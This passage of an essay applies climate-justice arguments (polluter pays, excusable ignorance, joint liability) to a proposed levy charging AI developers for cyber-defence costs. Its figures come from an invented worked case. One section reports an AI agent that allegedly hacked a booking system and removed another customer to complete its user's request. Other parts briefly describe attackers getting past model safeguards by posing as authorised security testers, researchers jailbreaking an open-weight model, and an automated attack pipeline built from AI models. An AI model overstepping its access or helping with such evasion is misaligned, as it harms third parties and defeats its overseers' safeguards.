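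New York has not collected any of the money. On 31 August 2026 Brenda Sannes, a federal judge, struck the law down, siding with industry groups and 22 Republican state attorneys general. Sannes held that the federal Clean Air Act and the federal government's power over foreign affairs prevented states from imposing such charges, according to the US Justice Department's *New York Judge Blocks State of New York’s Unconstitutional Climate Superfund Act* (2026). A second judge, Kevin Castel, ruled the same way on the same two grounds on 23 September and permanently barred the state from enforcing the law. New York had been due to send payment notices by June 2028 (Jones, *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*, 2026).

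Neither case necessarily settles the matter. The New York Public Interest Research Group (2026), which supports the law, urged the state to appeal. The Justice Department has also sued Vermont over its version of the law. The Supreme Court was due to hear Boulder County, Colorado's separate case against the oil company Suncor in autumn 2026. Experts quoted in Law360's *High Court Case Looms Over State Climate Superfund Fights* thought that decision might make the New York rulings much less important.

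The judges decided that a state was the wrong body to charge producers, but not whether charging them is fair. The half of their reasoning based on the Clean Air Act would not apply directly to an AI levy, because Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI. The half about foreign affairs might apply if an American state tried to bill a foreign developer such as D. A levy set by a national government, such as that of the US or UK, would avoid the dispute over state powers.

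### Frazier's AI superfund

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, proposed applying the same idea to AI before New York's law was signed. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) argues that AI labs, and large companies that adopt AI, knowingly create costs for the public and should help pay for them. If cyberattacks increase over five years and a meaningful fraction of them "can be traced to advances in AI", which Frazier calls "a big assumption", the developers should pay part of the public cost of recovery.

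The condition is a little easier to meet than it appears, because it refers to advances in AI in general. The British government could say that the November attack on its benefits system was AI-enabled, but not whose model the attackers had used. Such evidence could support a charge on AI developers as a group, but it does not help to divide the charge between them.

Frazier thinks dividing the burden among companies "may be easier than some think", because a handful of them had released the most advanced models. In October 2024 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can build on, and some had more than 100 million monthly users. But the number of models or users is no better a measure of danger than revenue, and a formula based on them might miss a small developer such as C. Frazier leaves the question open,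 and concludes that an AI superfund would work only if a government could determine each company's burden fairly and accurately.

Frazier's proposal would also make companies that replace workers with AI pay part of the cost of unemployment. Retailer E might owe something for that, but it would still owe nothing for attacks.

More recent discussion also considers ordinary lawsuits as a way to make AI companies pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes law professor Anat Lior, who thinks frontier labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility. She would also hold companies that host or deploy the models partly liable if their choices contributed to the harm. But like other lawsuits, these would do little to recover defence costs.

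### Where the parallel with fuel fails

Petrol does its damage when people use it as the seller intended. A litre produces much the same carbon dioxide whoever burns it, which is why Heede could work out emissions from production records. Harm from AI misuse comes from a small part of its use, and that part can vary a great deal from one firm to another. Suppose firms A and B have the same sales and each handle a billion requests a day, but one in a million of A's requests helps an attacker, compared with three in a million of B's. A charge on sales would treat the two firms alike, even though B helps attackers three times as often.

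The harm from AI is also easier to separate from the benefit. Petrol cannot run a car without releasing carbon, but an AI firm can try to refuse a burglar's requests while serving everyone else. The firm therefore has more room than an oil company to meet Shue's demand to make the product safer, and less of an excuse if it fails to.

The more important difference is that using AI to attack a hospital is a crime, while driving to work is legal. Many people think that when an adult freely decides to commit a crime, responsibility for the result passes to that person. Nobody makes a crowbar manufacturer pay for a burglary, because it sold a useful tool that most customers use lawfully and the burglar chose to misuse it.

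Frazier answers by comparing AI labs to carmakers. Carmakers don't pay for crashes that are purely the driver's fault, but they do pay for harm caused by defective vehicles, sometimes even to people outside the car. By the same reasoning, Frazier says, labs that cannot make a model resistant to serious misuse should not release it. The comparison is not very close, because a model that writes working attack code has done what its user asked, while a faulty brake has not. Protecting people from criminals is also harder than protecting users from their own mistakes. A saw guard works because the carpenter wants to avoid injury, but a hacker who meets a refusal will reword the request and try again.

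One better reply to the crowbar objection is that the misuse is foreseeable, since frontier firms have publicly warned that AI-enabled attacks are coming. But foreseeability is not enough by itself, because crowbar and telephone companies also know that some of their customers will use their products for burglary or fraud.

A stronger reply is that AI developers can control access to their models. The crowbar company cannot see or control how its product is used after the sale. A frontier firm that sells access over the internet runs the model on computers it controls, receives every request, and can close an account. We would expect a locksmith who opens doors for customers to ask whose house it is, and the firm is in a similar position. A developer that publishes its model's parameters has no such control afterwards, but it chose to give up that control knowing that strangers would use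 the model.

A firm that has control over how people use its model has a duty to use that control sensibly. But having control does not show that the firm should pay for the harm done by attackers who get past its safeguards anyway, any more than an honest locksmith should pay for the harm done by the one customer who deceived him with a convincing forged deed.

The third reply is that attackers often cannot be caught and could not pay if they were. A teenager with a laptop might do $50 million of damage. If the wrongdoer can't pay, the company that profited from the tool seems a better candidate to bear the cost than a victim such as a hospital. But this shows only that someone else must bear the cost, not that it should be the developer. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. Its money comes from a levy on motor insurers, and so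 ultimately from law-abiding motorists rather than carmakers. A similar fund for AI could collect from everyone who uses AI. If developers paid the levy and passed it on in their prices, the result might be much the same.

All three replies are about who should pay for a burglary. Defence costs are more like the cost of locks, which householders normally buy themselves. No court makes a convicted burglar pay for every lock in the city, so catching more criminals would not recover these costs either. The crowbar company doesn't pay for locks, because burglary was common before it opened and one more crowbar doesn't change how good a lock has to be.

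Suppose instead that a company invents a device that opens every lock now in use. It sells the device to locksmiths, but some fall into the hands of thieves, and ten million households have to spend $50 each on a better lock. Thieves are still to blame for the thefts, but the company's device has cost these households $500 million, including households that no thief ever visits. It is much harder to argue that the company has no responsibility for that cost. The company would have a good defence if the locks had already been worthless, or if a rival had been about to sell the same device.

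AI firms are somewhere between the two companies. A model that helps an attacker write a slightly better scam email is like the crowbar. A new model that finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them is closer to the lock-opening device, and the case for charging its maker is much stronger. The criminal's involvement is therefore a reason to charge developers only for the additional defence their models make necessary, which is how the worked case already sets its baseline. It may also be a reason to charge them less than that full amount, but no one has shown how much less, and Grasso and Heede's one-third share is no better justified for AI than for oil.

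### Should a firm that screens its users owe less?

Screening means checking who a customer is, watching for suspicious requests and closing the accounts of people who make them. If screening works, the firm adds less to the threat, and a bill in proportion to what it adds falls automatically.

Suppose firm A's model would add $2.5 billion to defence costs without screening. A spends $400 million a year on screening, which cuts the figure to $1.5 billion, its share in the worked case. This lowers A's bill by $1 billion, more than the screening cost. Firm B does no screening, but its model is less useful to attackers and also adds $1.5 billion.

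Under the polluter pays principle, A owes as much as B even though A has tried harder, because A costs hospitals and utilities just as much. If the state took the $400 million off A's bill, taxpayers would be paying for A's pollution control, which is the kind of subsidy the OECD's 1972 rule was meant to prevent. Grasso and Heede do propose a discount for oil companies that cut production faster than a set target, but as an incentive to act early. A similar discount for AI firms might make sense for a few years while screening methods are new.

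Screening can also move attackers without stopping them. If every criminal that A turns away downloads C's open-weight model and does just as much damage with it, A's share of the threat goes down, C's goes up, and the state still spends $10 billion. On the moral version of the principle, A should still get the credit, because it did not supply the attackers. On the economic version, the credit has brought the public no benefit. Some attackers would probably give up or do less damage with a weaker model, though, so screening would bring some benefit.

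Any credit should depend on results, because a firm can employ a thousand reviewers and still let most attackers through. A government could hire testers to pose as criminals and record how much time and money they needed to get useful help from each model. It would also have to check how the model treats honest users. An engineer protecting a hospital's network asks many of the same questions as someone trying to break into it, and a model that refused both would raise the hospital's defence costs. A firm that lets verified defenders through while keeping attackers out deserves more credit than one that refuses everybody.

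Courts might let careful firms pay nothing, rather than just give them a discount. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful. People who sued would then have to show that a firm had been negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. If A's screening was not negligent, A would owe nothing, and the public would pay the whole $1.5 billion that its model still adds.

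## Whether the firms must have known or been at fault

Under a strict polluter-pays principle, what a firm owes depends only on the harm it caused. A developer could object that it could not have known its model would help attackers. It could also admit that it knew, but say that it took every reasonable precaution. A firm may fail on one of these defences and still succeed on the other.

Countries that industrialised early often plead ignorance about the harm carbon does. Climate ethicists call this the *excusable ignorance* objection. It holds that people should not have to pay for harm they did if they did not know their conduct was harmful and were not in a position to find out. Climate ethicists usually date the end of this excuse to 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report. The date matters because much of the carbon was released before then.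 By a count that Caney cites, about half of the carbon released from fuel and cement between 1751 and the mid-2000s had been emitted by the mid-1970s.

### Caney's six replies

Caney considers six replies to the objection. The simplest is that polluters can no longer plead ignorance, because the effects of greenhouse gases have been common knowledge since the 1990s. Caney agrees, but points out that this reply doesn't apply to the emissions of earlier decades.

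Another reply is that responsibility began well before 1990, because people already had reason to think that carbon emissions might change the climate and should have taken precautions. Caney sees two difficulties with this. It is hard to say when the suspicion became strong enough to require precautions. Also, someone who had reason to suspect a danger should presumably pay less than someone who knew of it, and nobody has worked out how much less.

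A bolder reply is that ignorance made no difference to what anyone did. Carbon dioxide emissions from fuel and industry grew by 1.1% a year in the 1990s, when the danger was well known, and by more than 3% a year from 2000 to 2004. So emitters would probably have burned just as much fuel in 1950 if they had known. Caney accepts the evidence but thinks the reply unjust, because it treats people as wrongdoers for something they would have done, without giving them a fair chance to act well. Bowman (2024), in *Duties of Corrective Justice and Historical Emissions*, defends the reply and argues that it probably creates a duty to pay for some early emissions. Bowman may be right, because the early emitters caused the harm, and ignorance is a weak excuse if they would have done the same thing anyway.

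The fourth reply is strict liability, under which even those who were excusably ignorant of the harm would pay. Caney attributes this view to Neumayer and Shue, and rejects it as one-sided. A fair theory has to consider both the victims and those who pay, and people who could not have known of the harm can reasonably ask why they should pay.

The fifth reply is that people who could not have foreseen the harm they caused should still pay if they gained from what they did. Caney imagines someone who steps on a spot on the ground and, in a way nobody could have expected, hurts people on the other side of the world. Charging that person seems unfair, but they have much less to complain about if they also benefited from stepping there. However, this version sets no limit on what they owe, so a person who gained $10 could owe $1 million.

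Caney's own reply adds the limit. The excusably ignorant should pay for the harm they caused, but only as far as they gained from causing it:

*Payment = the cost of the harm or the gain from causing it, whichever is smaller*

Someone who unknowingly did $100 of harm and gained $30 would owe $30. If they had gained $300, they would owe the full $100. Caney thinks many people in rich countries would still have to pay under this rule, because heavy emitters have mostly gained a great deal.

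### Answering for harm without being to blame

García-Portela (2020), in *Moral Responsibility for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, objects that this debate treats ignorance as all or nothing. Knowledge of global warming came in stages. Svante Arrhenius published a study of the greenhouse effect in 1896, Guy Callendar presented data linking carbon dioxide to rising temperatures in 1938, and President Lyndon Johnson warned Congress about carbon dioxide in 1965. Long before 1990, emitters were weighing known benefits against suspected dangers, or should have been. They may have weighed them well, but because they acted for reasons, they can fairly be asked what those reasons were, and in that sense they are answerable for the result.

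García-Portela borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own, say because the child ran out from behind a rock and he had no time to stop. It would be wrong to make the driver pay as though he had been careless. But he would behave badly if he only said that it was not his fault, because he owes the family an acknowledgement and an expression of regret. García-Portela thinks that past emitters owe their victims much the same, and leaves open whether they also owe money.

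An expression of regret will not pay for a hospital's network monitoring, but acknowledgement can have some practical value in AI. A firm that discovers its model has a dangerous capability nobody expected owes defenders a prompt and full account of it, even if its ignorance was excusable. That account could save them a good deal of money.

### What frontier firms knew

Frontier firms have a much weaker claim to ignorance than Victorian mill owners. In 2019 OpenAI released the smallest version of a language model and held back the larger ones because it feared misuse. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House they would test their models for misuse, including weapons development. Weil (2024) points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed a statement in 2023 ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear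 war.

Those warnings were general, and a firm could have believed all of them without expecting hospitals to need new defences. By 2026 the warnings were specific. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) quotes two from Anthropic. In April the company announced that a new model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In June, when it launched Fable 5, it wrote that without safeguards the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage". Frontier firms have kept releasing more capable models since then, so the reply that Bowman defends has good evidence here too.

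Using a firm's own warnings against it could discourage other firms from giving warnings. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits already discourages developers from looking for dangers and reporting them. The definition of excusable ignorance helps because it covers only firms that were not in a position to know. A frontier firm that skipped the tests its rivals ran was in a position to know, so it should owe as much as they do.

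Ignorance is a better excuse in a few cases, such as early research. The Google researchers who in 2017 published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could hardly have foreseen attacks on benefit systems. If the charge falls on releasing a capable model, they would owe nothing anyway, because they only published a method.

Capabilities that developers did not foresee are a harder case. Ramakrishnan explains that users can often make a model much better at a task with a little extra training or software, and that the best ways of doing so may be discovered only after release. General-purpose models also have so many possible misuses that no developer can list them all. Developers can be slow to notice even what their own systems have done. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that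 it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

But a firm that knows its models often surprise it isn't excusably ignorant in the way Caney's walker is. It is more like a chemist who sells a new compound knowing that one in ten new compounds turns out to be poisonous. Caney would reduce the burden on people who merely had reason to suspect harm, though he doesn't say by how much, and the firm can ask for that reduction at most. Ignorance also stops being an excuse once the firm learns of the problem. If a firm sells access to a model, discovers the problem in April and leaves the model unchanged until December, ignorance excuses none of the harm done after April.

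Small open-weight developers have the best claim to excusable ignorance. Wündisch (2017), in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Individual Excusable Ignorance after 1990*, argues that individuals, even well-educated ones with plenty of information, may be excusably ignorant about their emissions long after governments have lost that excuse. A team of five that adapts a published model to write better code is in a similar position, since it cannot afford the tests that a frontier firm runs. Firm C in the worked case has a weaker claim because it gains $1 billion a year from AI and could pay for testing.

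### What Caney's limit does for firm B

The table applies the limit to the four developers, using each one's yearly gain from AI.

| Developer | Yearly gain from AI | Bill if it knew | Bill if excusably ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, frontier firm | $20bn | $1.5bn | $1.5bn |
| B, frontier firm | $5bn loss | $1.5bn | nil |
| C, small domestic open-weight developer | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| D, foreign developer | $4bn | $2bn | $2bn |

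Only B benefits from the limit. Its bill falls to zero, and someone else has to pay the $1.5 billion. C gets no relief because its bill equals its gain. The result for B also depends on what counts as a gain. A company that loses $5 billion a year may still have paid its staff very well and made its founders rich through their shares. If those gains count, B owes something.

But B is a frontier firm and almost certainly knew. Caney offers the limit to answer one complaint, that it is unfair to charge people for effects they could not have anticipated, and a firm that anticipated the effects cannot make that complaint. B's losses don't exempt it either. A motorist who drives into a fence on the way to a business meeting still has to pay for the fence, even if the meeting loses him money. If the limit applied to firms that knew, A would pay $1.5 billion and B nothing for the same amount of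 harm, only because A's business did better.

B might have a partial excuse. Suppose $300 million of its share comes from an old model, released before anyone could have expected it to find security flaws. Caney's limit would remove that part, and B would owe $1.2 billion. B has no surplus, though, so it may be unable to pay that much.

### Lawful and useful work

Even a firm that knew of the danger can say that it broke no law and that most of its customers do useful things with its models. Courts have made people pay in such circumstances. In *Powell v Fall*, an English case of 1880, sparks from a steam engine on a public road set fire to a haystack. The owner lost, although he had followed the law and had not been careless. Ramakrishnan quotes the ruling that "if a person uses a dangerous machine, he should pay for the damage". The judge added that if the machine does not earn enough to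 cover the damage, the public is better off without it. This is nearly the opposite of Caney's limit, under which a loss-making business owes nothing if its ignorance was excusable.

A firm can have to pay without having done wrong, as Neumayer argues about countries. But some useful activities seem too important to charge for. Shue distinguishes between subsistence emissions, which people need to live (such as methane from a poor farmer's rice field), and luxury emissions, which they could give up (such as exhaust from a sports car). Caney similarly exempts emissions that people need to survive, and the modified strict liability described above covers only "excessive" emissions.

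Very little frontier AI counts as subsistence, since nobody will starve if the next model comes out a year late. The best candidates are medical diagnosis and the tools that hospitals need to keep up with cyberattackers. But the same model may diagnose illnesses, defend networks and write attack code. A government can tax sports cars without taxing rice fields, but a tax on a model would fall on all its uses.

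Another approach could be to ask how much of the danger was necessary for the important uses. Suppose firm A's model adds $1.5 billion to defence costs. If A had let only vetted customers use the model's hacking abilities, and had given software makers two months' warning, the model would have added $900 million and still diagnosed just as many illnesses. The other $600 million is excessive in roughly Caney's sense, because A could have avoided it without taking anything important from anyone.

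That still leaves $900 million for hospitals and taxpayers to pay. Shue drew the distinction to stop rich countries from asking poor people to give up necessities, and A is not poor. It can spread the cost of a useful product over its customers. The distinction is therefore a good reason to protect some users, such as clinics in poor countries, from higher prices, but a much weaker reason to excuse A from paying.

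### Negligence and strict liability

Lawyers are similarly debating whether AI developers should pay for all the harm they cause or only for the harm they could reasonably have avoided. Axios describes an Australian case in which a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Under negligence, the ordinary rule in American courts, the removed customer could recover damages from the developer only by showing that the developer had failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability the customer would not have to show this.

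Ramakrishnan defends negligence, mainly because AI brings benefits that developers can't charge for. Suppose a release brings society $3 billion in benefits, of which the developer collects $1 billion, and does $2 billion of harm. Society gains $1 billion overall, but under strict liability the developer would lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model. Under negligence it would owe nothing as long as the release was reasonable. Ramakrishnan also imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a digital wallet and steal the money in it, a harm that hardly anyone would want the developer to pay for.

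These arguments are mostly about incentives. Ramakrishnan deliberately says little about fairness between the two sides, and thinks ordinary moral views conflict over when people should pay without being at fault. A hospital that bears part of the $2 billion could accept these arguments and still ask why it should pay.

Weil defends strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, the rule that American courts apply to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers. Weil argues that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether it was reasonable to drive such a large car. A court would likewise ask whether an AI firm had run the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have released such a powerful model at all. So a firm could follow standard practice, know that its safeguards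 were likely to fail, and owe nothing when they did. Porcaro argues that advanced AI carries a risk that care cannot remove, just as dynamite can throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful the blaster is.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would write strict liability into state law. It would apply only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, so most small developers would be exempt, whatever they knew. A developer could not avoid liability by showing that its model had "acted unexpectedly". One that published a model's parameters would be liable for five years, but only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable. Weil also limits strict liability to foreseeable harm. Both proposals are therefore milder than the strict liability that Caney rejects,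 which would charge even people who could not have known.

Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would adopt the rule without new legislation. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things rather than people who sell them. One influential statement of the law excludes activities in common use, which may soon include powerful AI. It is also hard to say which abilities are abnormally dangerous. The ability to attack a power grid probably qualifies and the ability to find flaws in simple code probably does not, but most of the abilities that worry defenders lie somewhere in between.

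The two sides also disagree about disasters too big for a firm to pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability either disaster would bankrupt the firm, so it might as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence it has some reason to choose the safer one, because a jury might then find that it had been careful enough. Weil accepts that bankruptcy limits what a firm can lose, but would solve the problem with extra damages after near misses, in which an AI system does a small amount of harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The firm would then pay for the risk as well as the harm. This works only if near misses are common. Weil thinks a thousand for every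 catastrophe would be enough, and that ten probably would not.

### Paying before anyone has been hurt

None of these rules would help a hospital that pays for network monitoring and is never attacked. A negligence claim would fail because nobody has injured the hospital, and probably also because its loss is purely financial. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law covers such losses only in narrow circumstances. Porcaro admits that the rule for abnormally dangerous activities has traditionally dealt with physical harm. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply only after a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths, $1 billion of property damage or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Weil's extra damages come closest because they charge for risk, but they still require an injured person to sue.

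Dropping the fault requirement is not enough either, because a scheme without one may still pay nothing until harm has occurred. A proposal described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier firms jointly liable when one of them causes a catastrophe it cannot afford to pay for. Even careful firms would have to contribute, but only after the catastrophe. The no-fault insurance that some legal scholars have proposed for injuries caused by AI would also pay people only after they were hurt.

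A levy can pay for defence in advance because a legislature can charge firms without finding that any did wrong or waiting for an attack. Ramakrishnan also thinks liability after the event is not enough, but wants mitigation, through laws that make developers investigate and reduce the dangers. Even with such laws, the hospital would need money for its monitoring. A legislature could make some allowance for firms' ignorance by exempting releases before a set date from the levy, much as New York's climate law counted only emissions from 2000 onwards.

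## The share caused by open and foreign models, or by no AI at all

In the worked case, a levy on frontier firms A and B would raise $3 billion of the defence programme's $10 billion cost. Open-weight developer C and foreign developer D cause another $3 billion, and the remaining $4 billion has no AI cause. Anyone who wants polluters to pay for defence has to explain how the other $7 billion would be covered.

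### Caney's Remainder

Caney found a similar gap in the climate debate. Some harm would be left over even if every polluter who could fairly be charged had paid. Caney calls this harm the Remainder, and it comes from the emissions of people who are now dead, natural changes in the climate, and emissions that poor people cannot reasonably give up.

Dead emitters have few counterparts in AI so far. The closest are volunteers who alter published models, sometimes to strip out the safeguards, and repost them under invented names. Nobody can find these people, so a government cannot bill them, just as it cannot bill emitters who have died. Closer counterparts will appear as companies fail and their models stay in circulation.

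Some of the threat would exist without AI, just as some climate change is natural. Caney cites an estimate that the sea will rise by just under two metres in Bangladesh by 2100, of which human-caused warming accounts for only 70 centimetres. A strict polluter-pays principle leaves people unprotected against the rest unless another principle determines who pays. Caney thinks leaving them unprotected is untenable, because a flood damages a family's vital interests whatever caused it. Likewise, an intruder who shuts down a hospital's wards harms its patients whether or not AI helped. The analogy is imperfect, though, because only natural disease has no culprit, and much of the non-AI threat comes from criminals and hostile states, who are themselves polluters but hard to catch. AI developers owe none of the $4 billion in either case.

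Caney makes an exception for the poor, so that the polluter pays principle never pushes anyone below a decent standard of living. This exception doesn't fit C well, because a company has no standard of living. C's bill would take its whole surplus of $1 billion, but its owners could still meet their basic needs. B has no surplus, but it isn't poor either, since its investors chose to bear the losses. The exception would better fit a university in a poor country that publishes a model for reading chest X-rays, which somebody then adapts for an attack.

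D does not belong in the Remainder, because it exists, has a surplus of $4 billion, and could fairly be charged $2 billion. But the state has no means of collecting the money.

| Part of the cost | Amount | Does anyone owe it as a polluter? | Can the state collect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.5bn | Yes | Yes |
| B | $1.5bn | Yes | Doubtful, as B has no surplus |
| C | $1bn | Yes, unless the state excuses it | Just about |
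| D | $2bn | Yes | No |
| No AI cause | $4bn | No AI developer does | No |

The Remainder is therefore $4 billion, or $5 billion if the state excuses C. The sum the state cannot collect is larger, at $6 billion with D's debt included, $7 billion if the state also excuses C, and $8.5 billion if B cannot pay.

### How close open-weight models are to the frontier

These figures depend on invented shares. Nobody has measured how much of the threat comes from open-weight models, though several researchers have measured how far those models trail the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own computers.

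Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score on a common index of ability and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Several earlier flagship models were between two and six months behind when they came out.

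Other measures give somewhat different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, which combined 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. The gap in hacking is the most relevant to defence costs. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

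The half-year lag between closed and open models gives defenders only a little time. A hospital that prepares this spring for attacks using the best closed model will probably need most of the same defences against an open model by winter.

Open-weight models can also raise defence costs without a frontier model. When programmers repair a flaw in the Firefox web browser, the repair becomes public before most users receive it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such repairs to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

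Developers can weaken an open-weight model before they publish it, but the effect may be small. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the published model solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. The filtering doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but it still solved more than twice as many as the previous Kimi, which solved 33.3%. An attacker could also have used an open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, that scored 85.7%.

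Safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests are also unreliable once the model is public. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but Moonshot's and Lee's results also suggest that open models now account for a substantial part of the threat.

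Some open-weight models are American, however. The best of these in Raschka's comparison was Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier. Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world, and an American government could bill it as easily as it could bill A. A government that treated all open-weight models as beyond its reach would excuse some developers that can easily pay.

### Naming the model behind an attack

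If investigators could identify the model used in most attacks, a government could estimate shares from a sample. No published figure shows how often investigators succeed. When they have, the attackers had usually been careless.

CrowdStrike, a security company, could identify the models that four hacking groups used between May and August because all four had left their servers open to anyone on the web. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, with some DeepSeek models, and got round the safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026). *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) examines requests to AI tools that run over the internet, such as Claude Code and Gemini, using records that researchers had collected from attackers' own machines.

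Samples like these probably overstate frontier firms' share. A company that sells access to its model receives every request and can keep a record, but a developer receives nothing when someone downloads its model and runs it at home. Suppose frontier and open models are each used in 50 attacks, and investigators identify the model in 20 of the frontier cases and 5 of the open ones. Frontier models would then account for 80% of the identified cases but only half of the attacks.

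Identifying the models involved would not always settle the shares either. In November Google described what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' system combined frontier models with models running on their own computers. The system monitored new patches, identified the flaw each one fixed, and wrote and launched an attack. Even a complete record of that operation would not settle how much of the damage to assign to each model.

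AI's total contribution is easier to estimate. Otto also reports that Google counted 22 flaws in August that attackers had exploited before the software's makers knew of them, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. If eight a month were the level without AI, AI would account for 14 of the 22, or 64%, close to the 60% in the worked case. But one month's count is weak evidence. The estimate could also be too low, because attackers were already using AI in 2025, or too high, because some of the increase may have had other causes.

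### Caney's replies about measurement

Caney's main answer to the problem of measuring how much harm each party caused is that a rule can be hard to apply and still be fair. That is as true of AI as of carbon, but it doesn't help a treasury work out a bill. A more useful point is that mitigation requires knowing the causes, whichever principle decides who pays. A government that finds out which models help attackers, in order to restrict them, can use the same information to set a levy.

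Caney also replies that the science is improving. Climate scientists had already linked the 2003 European heatwave to human influence when Caney wrote. Similar progress is less likely for AI, because hackers delete records and change their methods, and findings about this year's models may be out of date by next year. Testers may well get better at measuring how much a model helps an attacker, but that help is only one part of the model's share of the threat.

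So polluter pays still applies in principle, but any bill will be a rough estimate, and someone has to bear the risk that it is wrong. Suppose that, on the best evidence, firm A's share of the threat is somewhere between 10% and 20%. If the state charges A for 10%, or $1 billion, A has no real complaint, but taxpayers may be covering up to $1 billion that A owes. Courts normally make the person who demands money prove the amount, which favours the low figure. But A holds much of the evidence in its own records, so the state could reasonably start from the high figure and reduce it if A lets an auditor examine them.

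### Whether the frontier firms are jointly responsible

Charging the frontier firms for everything AI adds might be simpler. A and B would then pay $6 billion in total, or $3 billion each, which is double their own share. To justify this, the state would have to show that A and B are responsible for what C and D do, or that they should pay for it anyway.

The law sometimes makes one party pay for harm that several caused. If two people rob a bank, a court can make either of them repay all the money, because they shared a plan. A and D are competitors and have no shared plan.

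Courts have also imposed joint liability on people who had no plan to do harm. In the Californian case of *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who was hit in the eye by a pellet and could not prove whose gun it came from. The court held both hunters liable unless one could show that it was not his shot, because otherwise the victim would get nothing. This precedent seems more helpful to a hospital that cannot tell whose model an attacker will use, but both hunters had been careless and both were in court. If the state charges A for D's share, A has to pay for harm caused by an absent party.

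The same state's courts later dealt with absent producers. About two hundred companies had made DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. Decades later, the daughters could seldom find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the court made each company pay in proportion to its share of the market. In 1988 it made clear that no company had to cover the share of another that had closed or could not be sued, so the victims bore that loss.

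Polluter pays supports a rule for AI close to the DES rule, but with liability divided by share of the threat rather than share of the market. A judge who can't match a victim to a producer can make each producer pay a proportional share instead of making one pay for everyone. This leaves some of the harm uncompensated, but A did not cause that part.

Frontier firms would have a more limited joint responsibility under *shared residual liability*, in which they cover the damages from a catastrophe when the firm responsible cannot afford them. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, models the scheme on the American funds that make surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's claims. Riskier firms would contribute more, under a formula that might include each firm's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

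Suppose a government adapted this idea to defence costs, and B could pay nothing. A would owe B's $1.5 billion as well as its own, or $3 billion in all. A would owe the same amount if the frontier firms paid for everything AI adds, but here the state would collect only $3 billion in total, and A would still pay nothing for D.

Friedman's reason for the scheme also does not apply to D. Firms liable for one another's disasters have an incentive to watch each other, share safety tools and agree on standards. A may have some influence over B, which hires from the same pool of engineers and works under the same laws. It has hardly any over a foreign developer, and none over a stranger who has already downloaded a model. If A had to cover them as well, its bill would depend on behaviour it could do little or nothing to change.

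### Frontier work and its imitators

The causal argument for charging frontier firms more is that their work helps others catch up. These firms show which abilities are possible, publish some of their methods and train staff who move to rivals. Competitors can also train their own models on a frontier model's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign to distill its reasoning models. It blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign but offered no hard evidence, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026).

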